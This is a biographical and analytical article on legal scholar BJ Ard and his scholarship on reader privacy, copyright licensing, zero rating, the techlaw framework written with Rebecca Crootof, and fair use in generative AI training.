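# BJ Ard: Legal Career and Scholarship on Technology and Copyright

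## Education, legal practice and the Yale fellowship, to 2018

BJ Ard is an American legal scholar who writes about copyright and technology law and teaches at the University of Wisconsin Law School. Copyright law gives authors and other owners control over the copying, adaptation, distribution and performance of creative works, with limits that allow some uses by others. Technology law is less clearly defined and covers privacy, telecommunications, online platforms and, more generally, the difficulty courts and legislators have in applying existing rules to new devices and business practices.

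Ard studied at the University of Georgia until 2007, earning a B.A. summa cum laude and, according to the biography in Stanford Law School's *2020 Stanford* forum program, an M.A. in nonprofit organizations. Ard then earned a J.D. from Yale Law School in 2010, where he was managing editor of the *Yale Law Journal* and won the Stephen J. Massey Prize for work in the school's Community and Economic Development Clinic.

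From 2010 to 2011, Ard clerked for Judge R. Lanier Anderson III on the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Ard then spent two years in private practice at Irell & Manella in Los Angeles, a firm known for intellectual property litigation. Ard's University of Wisconsin Law School profile lists both posts.

### The Information Society Project and the Ph.D. in Law

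In 2013 Ard left practice for a resident fellowship at Yale's Information Society Project (ISP) and held it until 2017. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin founded the ISP and directed it throughout Ard's time there. Stanford Law School's *Jack Balkin* biography describes the ISP as an interdisciplinary center that studies law and new information technologies.

Resident fellows at Yale Law School's Information Society Project mainly write. *Information Society Project, Resident Fellowship* (2016), an advertisement from Ard's last year there, called for at least two academic works a year, three full days a week on the premises, attendance at every project event and help with the program. The fellowship paid $47,484 for one year, and fellows could apply for a second. People with their own funding could also apply. Ard stayed for four years and was also a doctoral student for part of that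 time, so the advertisement is a more reliable guide to the work than to Ard's own terms.

Yale announced the doctorate, the country's first Ph.D. in Law, in July 2012. The three-year program was for people who already held a law degree, and its first five students, chosen from 82 applicants, arrived in the autumn of 2013. The Yale Daily News reported that autumn that Dean Robert Post wanted to make graduates as competitive as possible in a troubled market for new law professors, while Bruce Ackerman, who taught the program's seminar with Tom Tyler, cared more about getting young scholars to take on foundational questions. Every student received full tuition and a living stipend.

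Critics doubted that the degree was needed, since a would-be professor could already combine a J.D. with a doctorate in economics or history, or take a teaching fellowship. Some also held that law is best studied through other disciplines and is not a discipline itself. Kan (2016), in *First law Ph.D.s set to graduate*, reported a further worry that other schools would copy Yale until would-be professors needed a doctorate to get hired. Gordon Silverstein, the assistant dean in charge, replied that the program was too small to affect the job market. Silverstein also thought the articles students wrote during the three-year program helped them more than the degree did.

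Ard's dissertation committee consisted of Balkin, Christine Jolls and Amy Kapczynski, all members of the Yale law faculty. Ard was still a candidate in 2016, when Rebecca Crootof, who later co-wrote with Ard, graduated with the first group. By then Ard had published three substantial articles, on reader privacy, copyright licenses and mobile data pricing.

### Reader privacy and third parties

Ard begins the 2013 privacy article *Confidentiality and the Problem of Third Parties* by observing that American legislators often protect a kind of information by regulating whoever usually holds it. For example, the rules on reading records restrict what a library may do with its records of who borrowed what, but do not cover the same information when someone else holds it.

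That arrangement worked while the library was the only party to the loan. It stopped working when libraries began to lend e-books through Amazon, which collects detailed records of what patrons read and does not have to follow the library rules. Patrons who borrow paper copies still have the old protection, but those who borrow e-books reveal much the same information to Amazon, and probably more, without it.

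Ard proposes attaching the duty of confidentiality to the information, whoever possesses it. Existing privacy commitments would then still apply when the intermediary changes, and would cover future data practices that nobody has yet thought to regulate. But it is harder to define a reading record than a library, especially when a bookseller, a device maker and an advertiser each hold a piece of one person's history, and a rule that binds all of them would have to include such a definition. Kaminski (2015), writing with a California attorney, cited the article in an opening footnote, which shows that privacy specialists were reading it, though not that they accepted the proposal.

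### Notice and remedies in copyright licensing

The second article concerns licenses for digital works. Someone who buys a game or a film online usually gets permission to use it on certain terms, and the legal effect of breaking a term depends on its type. If the term is a covenant, an ordinary promise, the copyright owner can sue for breach of contract and recover roughly what the breach cost. If it is a condition, the permission depends on it, and the copyright owner may be able to sue for infringement instead.

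The difference matters because infringement exposes the user to statutory damages under the Copyright Act, which require no proof of loss and start at $750 however trivial the breach. It also makes court orders against the user easier to obtain. The Act names six grounds for infringement. In *Notice and remedies in copyright licensing* (2015), Ard objects that owners who can label any term a condition can in effect add to that list as they please, in boilerplate that no reasonable consumer reads.

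The leading case was *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, in which Blizzard, a videogame developer, tried to use copyright to enforce license terms against cheating. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused, holding that a condition must have some "nexus" to the exclusive rights of copyright. Ard agrees that copyright owners' power should be limited but thinks this test is a poor way to do it, because it gives unclear guidance and endangers some useful licenses. Free-software and free-culture licenses let anyone reuse a work if they credit the author or share their own version on the same terms. Those requirements are enforceable through copyright because they are conditions, and a court might find that some of them have no close tie to an exclusive right.

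Ard considers other fixes little better. Standard terms would reduce the effort of reading, but courts are badly placed to choose the right ones and update them as licensing practice changes. Fair use, which permits some copying without permission, does not depend on whether the user knew about the term, and neither do copyright's other usual defenses. A judge also cannot award less than the statutory minimum when the breach is minor and the term was badly disclosed.

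Ard therefore turns to contract law, where courts dislike awards that exceed the injured party's loss and grant them only if the other side clearly understood and agreed. When it is doubtful whether a term is a condition, these courts also presume that it is not. Ard argues that a licensor who wants copyright's heavier remedies should have to give better notice than a contract ordinarily requires, with clear terms that the user will actually see. The Missouri Law Review's *Article Summary* (2015) calls this a "procedural solution", in which judges would look at how a licensor presents a term and leave its substance alone, so that unusual but useful licenses could survive.

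A test of presentation is limited because a harsh term in large type passes it. Ard accepts that some terms may be bad even when everyone has read them, and that new substantive limits could address those. The proposal also relies on public attention, on the theory that customers and politicians will resist terms in plain view. That seems plausible for a startling term in a popular game, but less so for the hundredth prominent notice in a month, since people skip boilerplate because reading it takes more effort than most purchases justify.

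### Zero rating and net neutrality

Zero rating exempts some online services from data charges, so a customer can open Facebook or Wikipedia for free but must pay for data to use other sites. By 2014, 45 percent of mobile operators worldwide offered at least one zero-rated service. *Beyond Neutrality* (Ard 2016) is mainly about the developing world, where most of the more than four billion people who could not afford Internet access lived.

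Net neutrality is the principle that companies that sell Internet access (carriers) should not discriminate between the sites and applications their customers use. It appeals because it lets a new service reach the public without asking a carrier's permission. Zero rating, which exempts some services from data charges, looks like a clear breach of this principle. In Stanford CIS's *Dear Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook is not, and should not be the internet*, the Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick calls it "the next big threat to innovation and free speech online", because it distorts competition and interferes with users' choices. A start-up can hardly compete with Facebook if its customers pay for data and Facebook's do not.

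The worry had some basis. The Canadian carrier Bell Mobility sold ten hours a month of its own video for five dollars, free of data charges. By some estimates, its customers paid up to 800 percent more for data from rivals such as Netflix. Canada's regulator stopped the practice. In India, more than 65 organizations signed a letter against Internet.org, a bundle of free sites that Facebook later renamed Free Basics, and the Indian regulator banned the program in February 2016.

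Defenders of zero rating typically conceded that it departed from net neutrality but argued that limited access was better than none. Ard goes further, arguing that zero rating can be defended on net neutrality's own grounds. This argument treats neutrality as a means to user choice, innovation and democratic participation. Ard groups these goals under "generativity", Jonathan Zittrain's term for a system's capacity to produce unanticipated change through contributions from a broad and varied audience. Carriers already discriminate against spam and viruses, which makes the network more generative. Ard would judge a zero-rating program by whether it has the same effect.

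Ard judges each program by who pays, who chooses the sites and how far users can speak as well as listen. A carrier that favors its own video service, as Bell did, scores badly on all three. Wikipedia Zero involved no payments or exclusive deals, and its users could edit articles. The most open model was mCent, in which advertisers paid for the data their advertisements consumed and also gave users data credit to use on any site. Someone who watched a one-megabyte advertisement might earn two megabytes.

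Ard cites the iPhone in discussing innovation. Zittrain and others had warned that Apple's control over applications would stifle outside developers, but more than a million third-party applications appeared. The example is evidence against the claim that gatekeepers always stifle invention. It is weaker evidence about free bundles of sites, because iPhone owners could still open any page on the web, which users with only Free Basics could not do.

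The case for or against zero rating depends almost entirely on what it displaces. A few free sites are a gain for someone with no access, and Ard thinks the critics cannot seriously deny this. Their better argument is that, in the long run, free access to a handful of sites may satisfy people enough that neither they nor their governments push for the whole Internet. Ard replies that it may equally work as a free sample. Facebook reported that more than half of those who tried Internet.org bought full access within thirty days, but Facebook had an interest in the result, and the figure does not show how many would have bought it anyway. Amba Kak's study of low-income young people in Delhi found that they preferred full-access plans even when these cost more or lasted a shorter time. This is evidence from one city against the fear that free sites leave people content. Ard concedes that published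 research was scarce.

Given how little is known, Ard would have regulators run policies they can learn from, rather than ban the practice or leave it alone. They could, for example, require some platforms to add a few megabytes of unrestricted data and see whether users' habits change. Such controlled trials are hard to run, since users in different groups live side by side and the market may change before the results arrive. Alternatively, each country could choose its own rules while committing in advance to monitor them, publish the results and defend its choice. Expiry dates would require regulators to review the rules.

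As safeguards, Ard would require carriers to disclose their deals with websites and charge competing sites the same price for data. Platforms would have to meet ordinary standards of privacy and security, and misleading offers of "free" service would be illegal. Ard opposes a ban on payments by websites, though it seems a natural remedy for favoritism. Carriers would still favor famous sites because they attract customers, and newcomers would lose the option of paying for similar treatment.

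The program's weakest point, as Ard recognizes, is that a trial may be hard to reverse. A social network becomes more useful with each person who joins, so a trial that gives Facebook millions of users may make it dominant before the trial ends. Ard would require platforms to exchange messages with their rivals and let users take their contacts elsewhere. But not every country has a regulator strong enough to impose this on Facebook, and without one the case for experimenting first is much weaker.

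Goodman (2017) cited the article at the start of a study of the same practice. Ard had drawn on a draft of that study for the point that net neutrality debates focus more on websites' interests than on users'.

### The Flo & Eddie briefs and the move to Arizona

Ard also drafted briefs for the ISP in *Flo & Eddie v. Pandora*. Flo & Eddie is the company of two founding members of the 1960s band the Turtles. Federal copyright did not then cover recordings made before February 15, 1972, so the company relied on a California statute that gave the owners of such recordings "exclusive ownership". It argued that this included a right to payment when the streaming service Pandora played the songs. Pandora denied that California had ever recognized such a right. The case mattered well beyond the Turtles because American radio stations had played records for decades without paying the owners of the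 recordings.

A trial judge let the claim go ahead in 2015, and on appeal the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court in 2017 what the statute meant. Before the state court answered, Congress passed the Music Modernization Act of 2018, which brought the older recordings into the federal system of digital royalties. The California court then dropped the question. The Ninth Circuit decided it in 2021, in Flo & Eddie's parallel suit against the satellite broadcaster Sirius XM, and held that California law gave no right to payment for public performance. That ruling also removed the legal basis of the performance claim against Pandora.

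Ard also began working with Crootof on a general framework for technology law while at Yale, around the time of a 2016 seminar there. In 2017 Ard became a visiting assistant professor at the University of Arizona's James E. Rogers College of Law, then joined the Wisconsin faculty in 2018.

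## The framework for technology law written with Rebecca Crootof, 2016 to 2026

Rebecca Crootof is a law professor at the University of Richmond who has written on autonomous weapons, cyber operations and liability for internet-connected devices. Crootof and Ard taught a seminar at Yale with Jack Balkin in 2016 and have since developed a general method for deciding how law should respond to technology. They use the term "techlaw" for the study of how law and technology shape each other.

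*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard 2021), a 70-page article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, gives the fullest account of the method. A handbook chapter followed, *Legal responses to techlaw uncertainties* (Ard and Crootof 2024), and then a coursebook, *Technology Law* (Ard and Crootof 2025). The order of their names varies across publications because, as they explain in a footnote to the 2021 article, they could not tell which of them had contributed more.

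They released the coursebook in chapters from September 2025. In the first chapter, as it stood that October, they invited comments and referred readers to chapters numbered as high as 16. A year later the University of Richmond's *Technology and the law* (2026) announced the book's publication and described it as the first open-access coursebook on the subject. Crootof said there that both authors had taught technology law for years, but most available books dealt with single technologies or older subjects such as privacy. Their book applies one method to railroads, smartphones and imaginary devices such as teleporters. According to their description on The Living Library's *Technology Law* page, students need no prior experience with technology.

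Crootof and Ard would begin the analysis of a new technology with the legal uncertainties it creates, because the same uncertainties recur across different technologies. Writers often begin instead by asking what is exceptional about the technology, then call for new law or a new agency if they find a good deal and conclude that existing rules will do if they don't. Crootof and Ard think this habit keeps specialists apart and has them solve the same problems repeatedly. Sorting the uncertainties also helps people who are arguing about different questions without realizing it. For example, whether Uber drivers count as employees under present law is a different question from whether treating them as employees would be fair.

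### Identifying the uncertainty

The first step is to identify the kind of doubt. Application uncertainty is doubt about whether and how existing law applies, such as whether a speed limit that legislators wrote for human drivers binds a self-driving car. Normative uncertainty is doubt about what the law is for. If the limit exists because people react slowly, it may be pointless for a self-driving car, but if it exists to save fuel, it still makes sense. Institutional uncertainty is doubt about who should decide. Courts can extend the old rule but have no general power to make new ones, legislators lack an agency's expertise, and the federal road-safety agency knows more about road safety than robotics.

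Application uncertainty may come from a gap, where perhaps no law applies, or from an overlap, where several laws apply and may conflict. U.S. federal law has a gap for 3D-printed guns because it regulates the sale and transfer of guns but doesn't require a license to make them for personal use. The gap mattered little while making a gun at home took money and skill. Cryptocurrency is an example of overlap because different regulators have treated it as a currency, a security and a commodity, each with its own rules.

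The same invention can look like an overlap or a gap in the law. Crootof and Ard borrow an example from the classes of another law professor, Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in which a society has one set of rules for houses and another for boats, and then someone invents the houseboat. One lawyer may say that both sets apply and ask which should prevail, while another says that neither fits. Calling it an overlap favors clarifying old law and calling it a gap favors writing new law, so people with an interest in the outcome will choose the description that suits them. A smart speaker raises the same problem because it is partly a good and partly a service. If the maker switches off the service, it is unclear whether the buyer can rely on the warranty that the law attaches to goods.

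A rule can produce a bad result even when it is clear how it applies. Armies may not attack civilian "objects", but a group of experts on the law of war concluded that civilian data is not an object because nobody can see or touch it. On that reading, an army may not destroy a bank branch but may destroy the bank's records. Such a rule is underinclusive, meaning that it covers too little to achieve its purpose. The library privacy laws that Ard criticized in 2013 are also underinclusive. An overinclusive rule restricts useful conduct without good reason. One example is a net neutrality law that bans the kind of zero rating Ard defended in 2016. The aims of the law can also change. During the Industrial Revolution, American courts began to require accident victims to prove carelessness, which protected young industries. In the 1960s, courts expanded manufacturers' liability again.

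Ard and Crootof have changed their definition of normative uncertainty. In 2021, they said it arose when the law was arguably unable to accomplish its aims, a definition that largely takes those aims as given. *Technology Law* extends the term to any doubt about which values or policies the law ought to serve. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2021 article already discussed aims that evolve. But the new definition better fits questions such as whether anyone should use facial recognition at all, which is hard to describe as a law failing to achieve its aims. However, almost any policy dispute about technology now qualifies, so the category is less useful for distinguishing between disputes.

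The 2021 article gives institutional uncertainty the least space because Ard and Crootof planned a separate paper on it. Their main example is railroad regulation. In the 1880s Congress wanted to control shipping rates, but it lacked the economic knowledge to set them and doubted that courts, working case by case, could act fast enough, so in 1887 it created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The opposite problem is having too many regulators. A modern John Deere tractor contains so much software that ten or more federal agencies may have some claim to regulate it.

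### Permissive and precautionary approaches

Crootof and Ard want lawmakers to decide how cautious to be before choosing a rule. The most permissive approach is to leave a technology alone until some harm looks likely and serious enough. The most precautionary is to restrict it until its backers show that it is acceptable, as the Food and Drug Administration does with new drugs. Crootof and Ard think officials often adopt one approach or the other without noticing. They also reject the idea that cost-benefit analysis is a neutral alternative, because the analysis takes time and leaving the technology alone in the meantime is the permissive approach.

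The familiar arguments are about innovation and risk. Waiting lets lawmakers learn what a technology does and keeps them from regulating technologies that never arrive, such as weather control, for which some lawyers proposed whole international regimes in the late 1960s and 1970s. But while lawmakers wait, people build the technology into their homes and infrastructure, and changing it later may cost more than anyone will pay. Precaution allows time for study, but sometimes patients die because a cancer drug that would have saved them is delayed.

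Crootof and Ard put more weight on who has to campaign if the first decision turns out to be wrong. They rely on public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics and predicts that a small group with a lot at stake will organize more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Under a permissive approach, people harmed by a technology must argue for a rule. If they are the general public, and the profits go to a few companies, they may lose for a long time. For example, evidence that leaded gasoline endangered health emerged as early as the 1920s, but industry lobbyists held off regulation for more than fifty years.

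Under a precautionary approach, the companies have to do the campaigning, and they have the money and motive to do it. Lawmakers are therefore more likely to hear about a needless restriction than about a missing one. How quickly lawmakers act also depends on the power of the people affected, as well as their number. Congress passed a reporting requirement on foreign deepfakes about a year after the public first heard of them, when politicians were the expected victims. People awaiting trial in GPS ankle monitors can expect to wait longer for help.

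This is a good reason to lean toward precaution where profits are concentrated and harms are spread thinly, but the argument does not always favor precaution. The patients who would benefit from a drug that has not been developed yet are scattered too, and nobody lobbies for a start-up that a restriction kept from forming. Crootof and Ard concede part of this when they write that whether people harmed by inaction can get a rule corrected depends on how concentrated and powerful they are.

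### Analogy, new law and reassessment

The last step is to choose a legal response. Most often, judges and officials extend an existing rule by analogy. Adapting an idea of Balkin's, Crootof and Ard ask which characteristics of a technology are "legally salient", meaning relevant to the particular rule and its purpose. For example, cars and wagons both have four wheels, which matters to a rule about axles but not to one about speed.

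The outcome of the Supreme Court's 2014 *Aereo* case depended almost entirely on what the justices compared the service to. Aereo rented its subscribers small antennas that picked up broadcast television and sent it to their own devices. The company likened this to a home antenna and a video recorder, both lawful. The majority likened it to cable television and found infringement. The dissenting justices thought it was more like a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, which would make the customers responsible for any illegal copying.

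A bad analogy can last a long time. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines, so a submarine had to make sure that a merchant ship's passengers and crew were safe before sinking the ship. Submarines had no room to take them aboard, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, but it still technically binds the countries that joined the treaties.

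When no analogy works, lawmakers can write a new rule, but they must decide how closely to tie it to a particular technology. A park could ban AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt someone. Lawmakers often prefer broad, technology-neutral wording because they expect it to outlast particular devices. Crootof and Ard think lawmakers overrate this approach. Broad wording gives more power to the courts and companies that interpret it, and it may contain hidden assumptions about the technology of its day. For example, the old doctrine that a landowner's rights extend up to the heavens caused no trouble until there were airplanes.

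Tech-specific rules are clearer and leave less room for creative interpretation, but they become outdated sooner. The Audio Home Recording Act excluded recordings on computer hard drives, so it did not cover MP3 players, and it was effectively obsolete in less than six years. Following the law professor Paul Ohm, Crootof and Ard point out that a short life can be an advantage. A rule about one device in effect expires when people move on to another, which is useful if legislators knew little when they wrote it. Outdated rules can still linger, though, as with a New York statute that in 2019 still required a seat for the elevator operator.

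The most drastic response is to reassess a whole body of law or the institution that runs it, as American courts did with accident law and Congress did with the railroads. How cautious to be and which response to use are separate choices. For example, Congress took a permissive approach to the internet by writing new law that limited online services' liability for what their users posted.

### A worked example

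*Technology Law* cites Crootof's 2024 article "Remote Repossession" as a deliberate use of the method. In the article, Crootof considered what the law should do if a car company used a car's self-driving features to make it drive away after a missed payment.

Crootof began with application uncertainty, asking whether the existing law of repossession should cover this. A standard way to answer is to ask how best to preserve the law's purpose, which here is public safety. It helped to know that other technologies tend to shift responsibility for an accident from the people best able to prevent it to whoever was closest. The usual analysis would have ended there, with advice to judges on how to decide lawsuits.

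Crootof also looked for uncertainties beyond safety, and concluded that the technology threatened implicit rights to some due process, some dealings with a human being, and freedom from harm by companies acting at a distance. Presumably nobody had needed to spell these rights out while a repossession required a person to turn up. In the method's terms, the threat to them is a normative problem. It leads to an institutional one, because Crootof thought that courts deciding cases in the ordinary way were badly placed to consider the full range of rights.

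Crootof favored a precautionary approach and, citing the weakness of courts, wanted the threatened rights written into law before the practice spread. The question of who must campaign for legal change also supports precaution, since borrowers who miss payments are scattered and short of money, and lenders are neither. Crootof and Ard had earlier listed repossession agents, landlords and public utilities as possible analogies for a company that controls a customer's device remotely, each of which would give the company a different duty. For cars, Crootof instead proposed new law, a response that largely follows from the precautionary approach. A legislature would still have to decide whether to cover only cars or any product that a seller can take back or disable remotely.

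The example is weak evidence that the method produces better answers, because one of its inventors applied it and *Technology Law* concedes that someone who had never heard of the method could have reached the same conclusions. Here it served as a checklist that kept a lawyer from stopping the analysis too early.

### Exceptional technologies

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in 2015 that robotics is an exceptional technology, whose features account for its effect on the law, and that lawyers could approach it with lessons from the internet. Crootof and Ard credit Calo with inspiring their attempt to connect separate fields, but they disagree that only exceptional technologies deserve this treatment. In *Technology Law*, they argue that whether last year's speed limits apply to this year's Honda Civic is also a legal question, and that it is worth asking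 why everyone can answer it immediately. Part of the reason is that safety standards, product liability and traffic enforcement already provide a stable background.

This is persuasive about how to study the subject but less useful to a legislator, who cannot examine every new car model and needs a way to choose which technologies deserve attention. The coursebook invites readers to consider which uncertainties are worth exploring, which leaves much of the choice open.

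In 2025 Calo also published a method, in the book *Law and Technology*. Wu (2026) writes in *Book review* that Calo's method is to define the technology, work out how it affects people's lives, analyze the legal problem against a stated set of values and then choose an intervention. Calo, Crootof and Ard all reject the idea that technology inevitably outpaces the law, and all want writers to be open about their values. The main difference is that Calo starts from the technology, while Crootof and Ard start from legal uncertainty. A lawyer who starts from legal uncertainty may overlook an effect that nobody has yet turned into a legal question, while one who starts from the technology may more easily mistake an old problem for a new one. Wu suggests, as one alternative, beginning with existing laws and looking for gaps and overlaps, which is close to what Crootof and Ard had already proposed.

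Reviewers welcomed Calo's book as filling a gap in the field. Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, wrote that the field had long lacked a systematic and teachable method, and Gervais (2026), in Jotwell, complained that it had relied on intuition and analogy for decades. Both were writing after Crootof and Ard published their framework in 2021, so specialists probably did not yet widely share that framework.

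### The law of the horse and Madison's review

An older objection is that technology law should not be a subject at all. At a 1996 conference on internet law, Judge Frank Easterbrook compared the topic to "the law of the horse". He argued that a course collecting cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them would miss the principles that unite those cases, and that students would do better to learn torts and property. He added that lawyers know little about computers and that their predictions would probably be wrong. Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that studying the internet offered a general lesson about how design regulates behavior alongside law, just as the construction of skyscrapers makes a statute against stealing them unnecessary.

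Ard and Crootof agree with Easterbrook that not every new technology needs its own field. They think both sides missed a middle ground, the study of how law and technologies interact in general. Traditional subjects can also be narrow, with criminal lawyers working on sentencing algorithms and military lawyers on autonomous weapons, each starting from nothing. Their general approach deals well with the complaint about narrowness but less well with Easterbrook's worry about dilettantism, since a course on every technology requires knowledge of more machines and more law. Ard and Crootof accept that their course cannot cover the fine points of privacy or intellectual property, and they present it as an addition to courses on those subjects.

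The law professor Michael Madison reviewed a draft of the 2021 article for Jotwell, a site where scholars recommend work they like, and Ard and Crootof thank Madison for suggestions in the published version. Madison's reservations are therefore more informative than the praise. In *No Machines in the Garden* (Madison 2021), Madison called the article a clear, well-organized field guide with few details that would be new to people who follow technology policy. Madison considered it more a tool for understanding than a method for reaching a judgment, and noted that Ard and Crootof never applied the whole framework to one case, real or imaginary. They also left the comparison of institutions for later. Madison thought they were right to rely on analogy, but that approach depends on how legal reasoning works in practice, an empirical question they did not examine.

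The coursebook partly answers the complaint about application with "Remote Repossession" and exercises for students. Ard and Crootof claim less than Madison asked for about the method's ability to reach a judgment. They aim for a workable solution that people will later have to revisit, and they expect disagreement about which solution is best.

### Legal disruption and the history of the automobile

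Ard has also written alone about "disruption", a word that some scholars use for technologies that pose unusually hard legal problems. In a 2020 draft, which Crootof and Ard summarize, Ard argued that legal disruption depends on whether existing institutions can deal with the uncertainties that a technology raises. If Ard is right, the same device could throw one legal system into confusion and cause little trouble in another with better-equipped agencies. This argument adds to the joint article, which is thinnest on institutions. Ard's essay "Making Sense of Legal Disruption" appeared in the online companion to the Wisconsin Law Review in 2022. *Technology Law* cites it for the point that such labels assume existing rules must be adequate for any technology that is not disruptive.

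Ard and the historian William Novak edited a manuscript on the automobile by Willard Hurst, a Wisconsin scholar who helped found the modern study of American legal history. The edition adds an extended historical case to a body of work that otherwise relies mostly on short examples. The car suits the purpose because it has raised doubts about how existing law applies, both early in its history and recently. In 1916 a federal court in Montana held that a law on seizing wagons that carried liquor did not cover an automobile. A century later, regulators had to consider whether a driverless truck must stop for the ten-hour daily rest meant for human drivers.

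## Copyright scholarship and the turn to generative AI, 2019 to 2026

Much of Ard's copyright scholarship at Wisconsin concerns how much control authors should have over what others do with their work. Three articles published between 2019 and 2022 deal with the right to exclude, public access and the video game industry. By 2023 Ard was also working on generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or music.

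### Exclusion, access and video games

*More Property Rules than Property?* (Ard 2019) is about the right to exclude, an owner's power to stop others from using a thing. Legal economists distinguish two ways of protecting that power. A property rule forbids use without the owner's consent, and courts enforce it with orders or with penalties heavy enough to deter violations. Under a liability rule, someone may use the thing without consent but must pay for the owner's loss. Courts sometimes apply a liability rule even to land. If a builder honestly mistakes a boundary and puts a wall a few inches over it, a judge may order the builder to pay the landowner rather than remove the wall.

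The title raises the possibility that patents and copyrights get firmer protection than ordinary property. In 2006 the Supreme Court held in *eBay v. MercExchange* that a patent owner who proves infringement is not automatically entitled to a court order against it, but the threat of damages can also deter infringement. Copyright's statutory damages, which Ard had criticized in the 2015 licensing article, give people a strong reason to ask permission even when no judge would forbid the use.

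Exclusive rights encourage creation by letting authors charge for their work, but the price keeps some people from reading it or building on it. *Taking Access Seriously* (Ard 2021) examines this limit on access, a concern also found in Ard's earlier work on zero rating.

*Creativity Without IP?* (Ard 2022) considers whether people would create without intellectual property rights. Scholars had pointed to fields such as stand-up comedy and tattooing, where creativity flourishes with little help from copyright, and skeptics had replied that these fields were too small to prove much. The paper examines video games, a far larger business. Copyright covers a game's code, art and music but not its rules, so a studio may build a rival game that plays the same way. Large studios invest in features that are expensive to imitate, while small independent developers rely partly on a community that disapproves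 of copycats. Neither defense works well for simple phone games, which rivals can easily clone.

The industry's success is good evidence that game designers don't need exclusive rights in the way a game plays, but little evidence for abolishing copyright, because studios still own everything else in the game. In hindsight, the phone games also look like an early case of the problem that generative AI raises for illustrators and writers, whose main protection against imitators was often the skill and time imitation required.

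### Fair use and transformative use

Judges decide case by case whether unauthorized copying is fair use, weighing four factors listed in the Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the original's market or value.

Arguments about purpose usually concern transformative use, which compares the purpose and character of the copying with those of the original. The Supreme Court adopted this inquiry in 1994 in a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". Courts later extended it to copying that changed nothing in the original. Google scanned more than 20 million books to build a search index, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that this was fair use because Google helped people find books and showed them only snippets.

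The Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2023. Andy Warhol had made portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to a magazine. The Court held that this use had substantially the same purpose as the photograph, so the first factor favored Goldsmith even though Warhol had changed the picture's look. Two months later, according to his University of Wisconsin Law School profile, Ard spoke to Wisconsin lawyers about the decision under the title "The Concept Formerly Known as Fair Use".

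Ard also co-writes sections of *Nimmer on Copyright*, the leading copyright treatise, and has covered fair use there since 2023 and generative AI since 2024. Judges and practicing lawyers consult a treatise mainly to learn what the law is, while Ard's article on generative AI proposes a different way of deciding fair-use cases.

### The argument of "Copyright's Latent Space"

Ard presented versions of the article in September 2023 and February 2024, and the Cornell Law Review published it in 2025. The article begins with the technology.

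An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, often in very large numbers. To show the scale, *Training on Trial* (Bruni 2026) cites LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion such pairs. In a common method, software adds random noise to a picture, has the model predict the noise, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model can start with pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture that fits a written description. Training also produces a latent space, an internal numerical map on which related concepts lie close together. Developers have to copy the pictures for training, and that copying is infringement unless a defense such as fair use applies.

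In *Copyright's Latent Space* (Ard 2025), Ard argues that transformative use is hard to judge while a developer is training a model, because the model's abilities and eventual uses, and therefore the purpose of the copying, are still unsettled. The same image model could later help an architect sketch a lobby or let a publisher stop hiring illustrators. Defining the purpose of training as learning patterns does little to separate fair copying from unfair, since that description would fit almost any model, including one meant to imitate a single painter.

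Ard avoids the difficulty by asking why courts care about purpose. Someone who copies for a new purpose usually sells to different customers without harming the original's market. Purpose is therefore a proxy for whether the use intrudes on markets that rightly belong to the copyright owner. Bruni gives a reason to think this proxy is least reliable for AI. In earlier cases, a transformative use was likely to serve a separate market, but an AI system can compete with the works it was trained on even if the training was transformative.

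Asking about markets only partly solves the timing problem, because nobody knows during training which markets a model will enter. But it works well for lawsuits filed after release, when a judge can see how customers use the product.

A judge still has to decide which markets belong to the copyright owner. Lost income cannot be the whole test, because a scathing review may reduce a novel's sales without infringing its copyright. Lost license fees are no better as a test, because any owner can claim them, and the claim assumes that the copier needed a license, which is the point in dispute. Bruni warns courts against this circular reasoning and against dismissing new licensing markets too readily.

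Ard looks for the answer in the principles that judges follow without stating them, which the title calls copyright's latent space. The main one is a distinction between authorial value, which is market value that comes from an author's creative choices, and non-authorial value, which comes from elsewhere, such as facts, familiar tropes or other people's investment. Ard finds that courts let users exploit non-authorial value even when this harms the copyright owner, and proposes that judges in fair-use cases ask directly which kind of value the user is exploiting.

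The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Google v. Oracle* fits this account well. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform so that programmers could use commands they already knew to write Android applications. The Court held that this was fair use, partly because much of the code's value came from the time that programmers, rather than the copyright owner Oracle, had spent learning it.

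The distinction would let the developer of an image generator use the appearance of herons or the conventions of film noir posters, while a painter's particular arrangement of figures would be authorial. An artist's style is harder to classify because copyright does not protect style as such, but a distinctive style results from creative choices, and clients pay for it.

Ard acknowledges that the precise line remains unsettled and that courts have drawn it differently across creative fields to balance copyright's competing aims in each. This makes the theory more believable as a description of what judges do, but less useful to the developer of a general-purpose model, who copies from every field at once and wants to know beforehand whether the copying is lawful.

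### Artists and licensed training data

Ard argues that a model trained entirely on licensed works may still displace human creators. He is responding to a common argument against fair use, which holds that copyright exists to support artists, AI threatens their living, and courts must therefore make developers pay. If the developer has permission for every picture, artists have no copyright claim, but they can still lose work because the system makes comparable pictures cheaply and quickly, whether or not it duplicates any particular one.

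This is a strong objection to relying on fair use to save artists' jobs, but a weaker reason to grant fair use, because license fees would at least pay some copyright owners and might slow developers down. However, the owner is often a publisher or picture agency, and the artist may receive little of the fee. Bruni also reports a worry that a licensing requirement would entrench companies that have their own data or can afford to buy it, leaving a few dominant firms.

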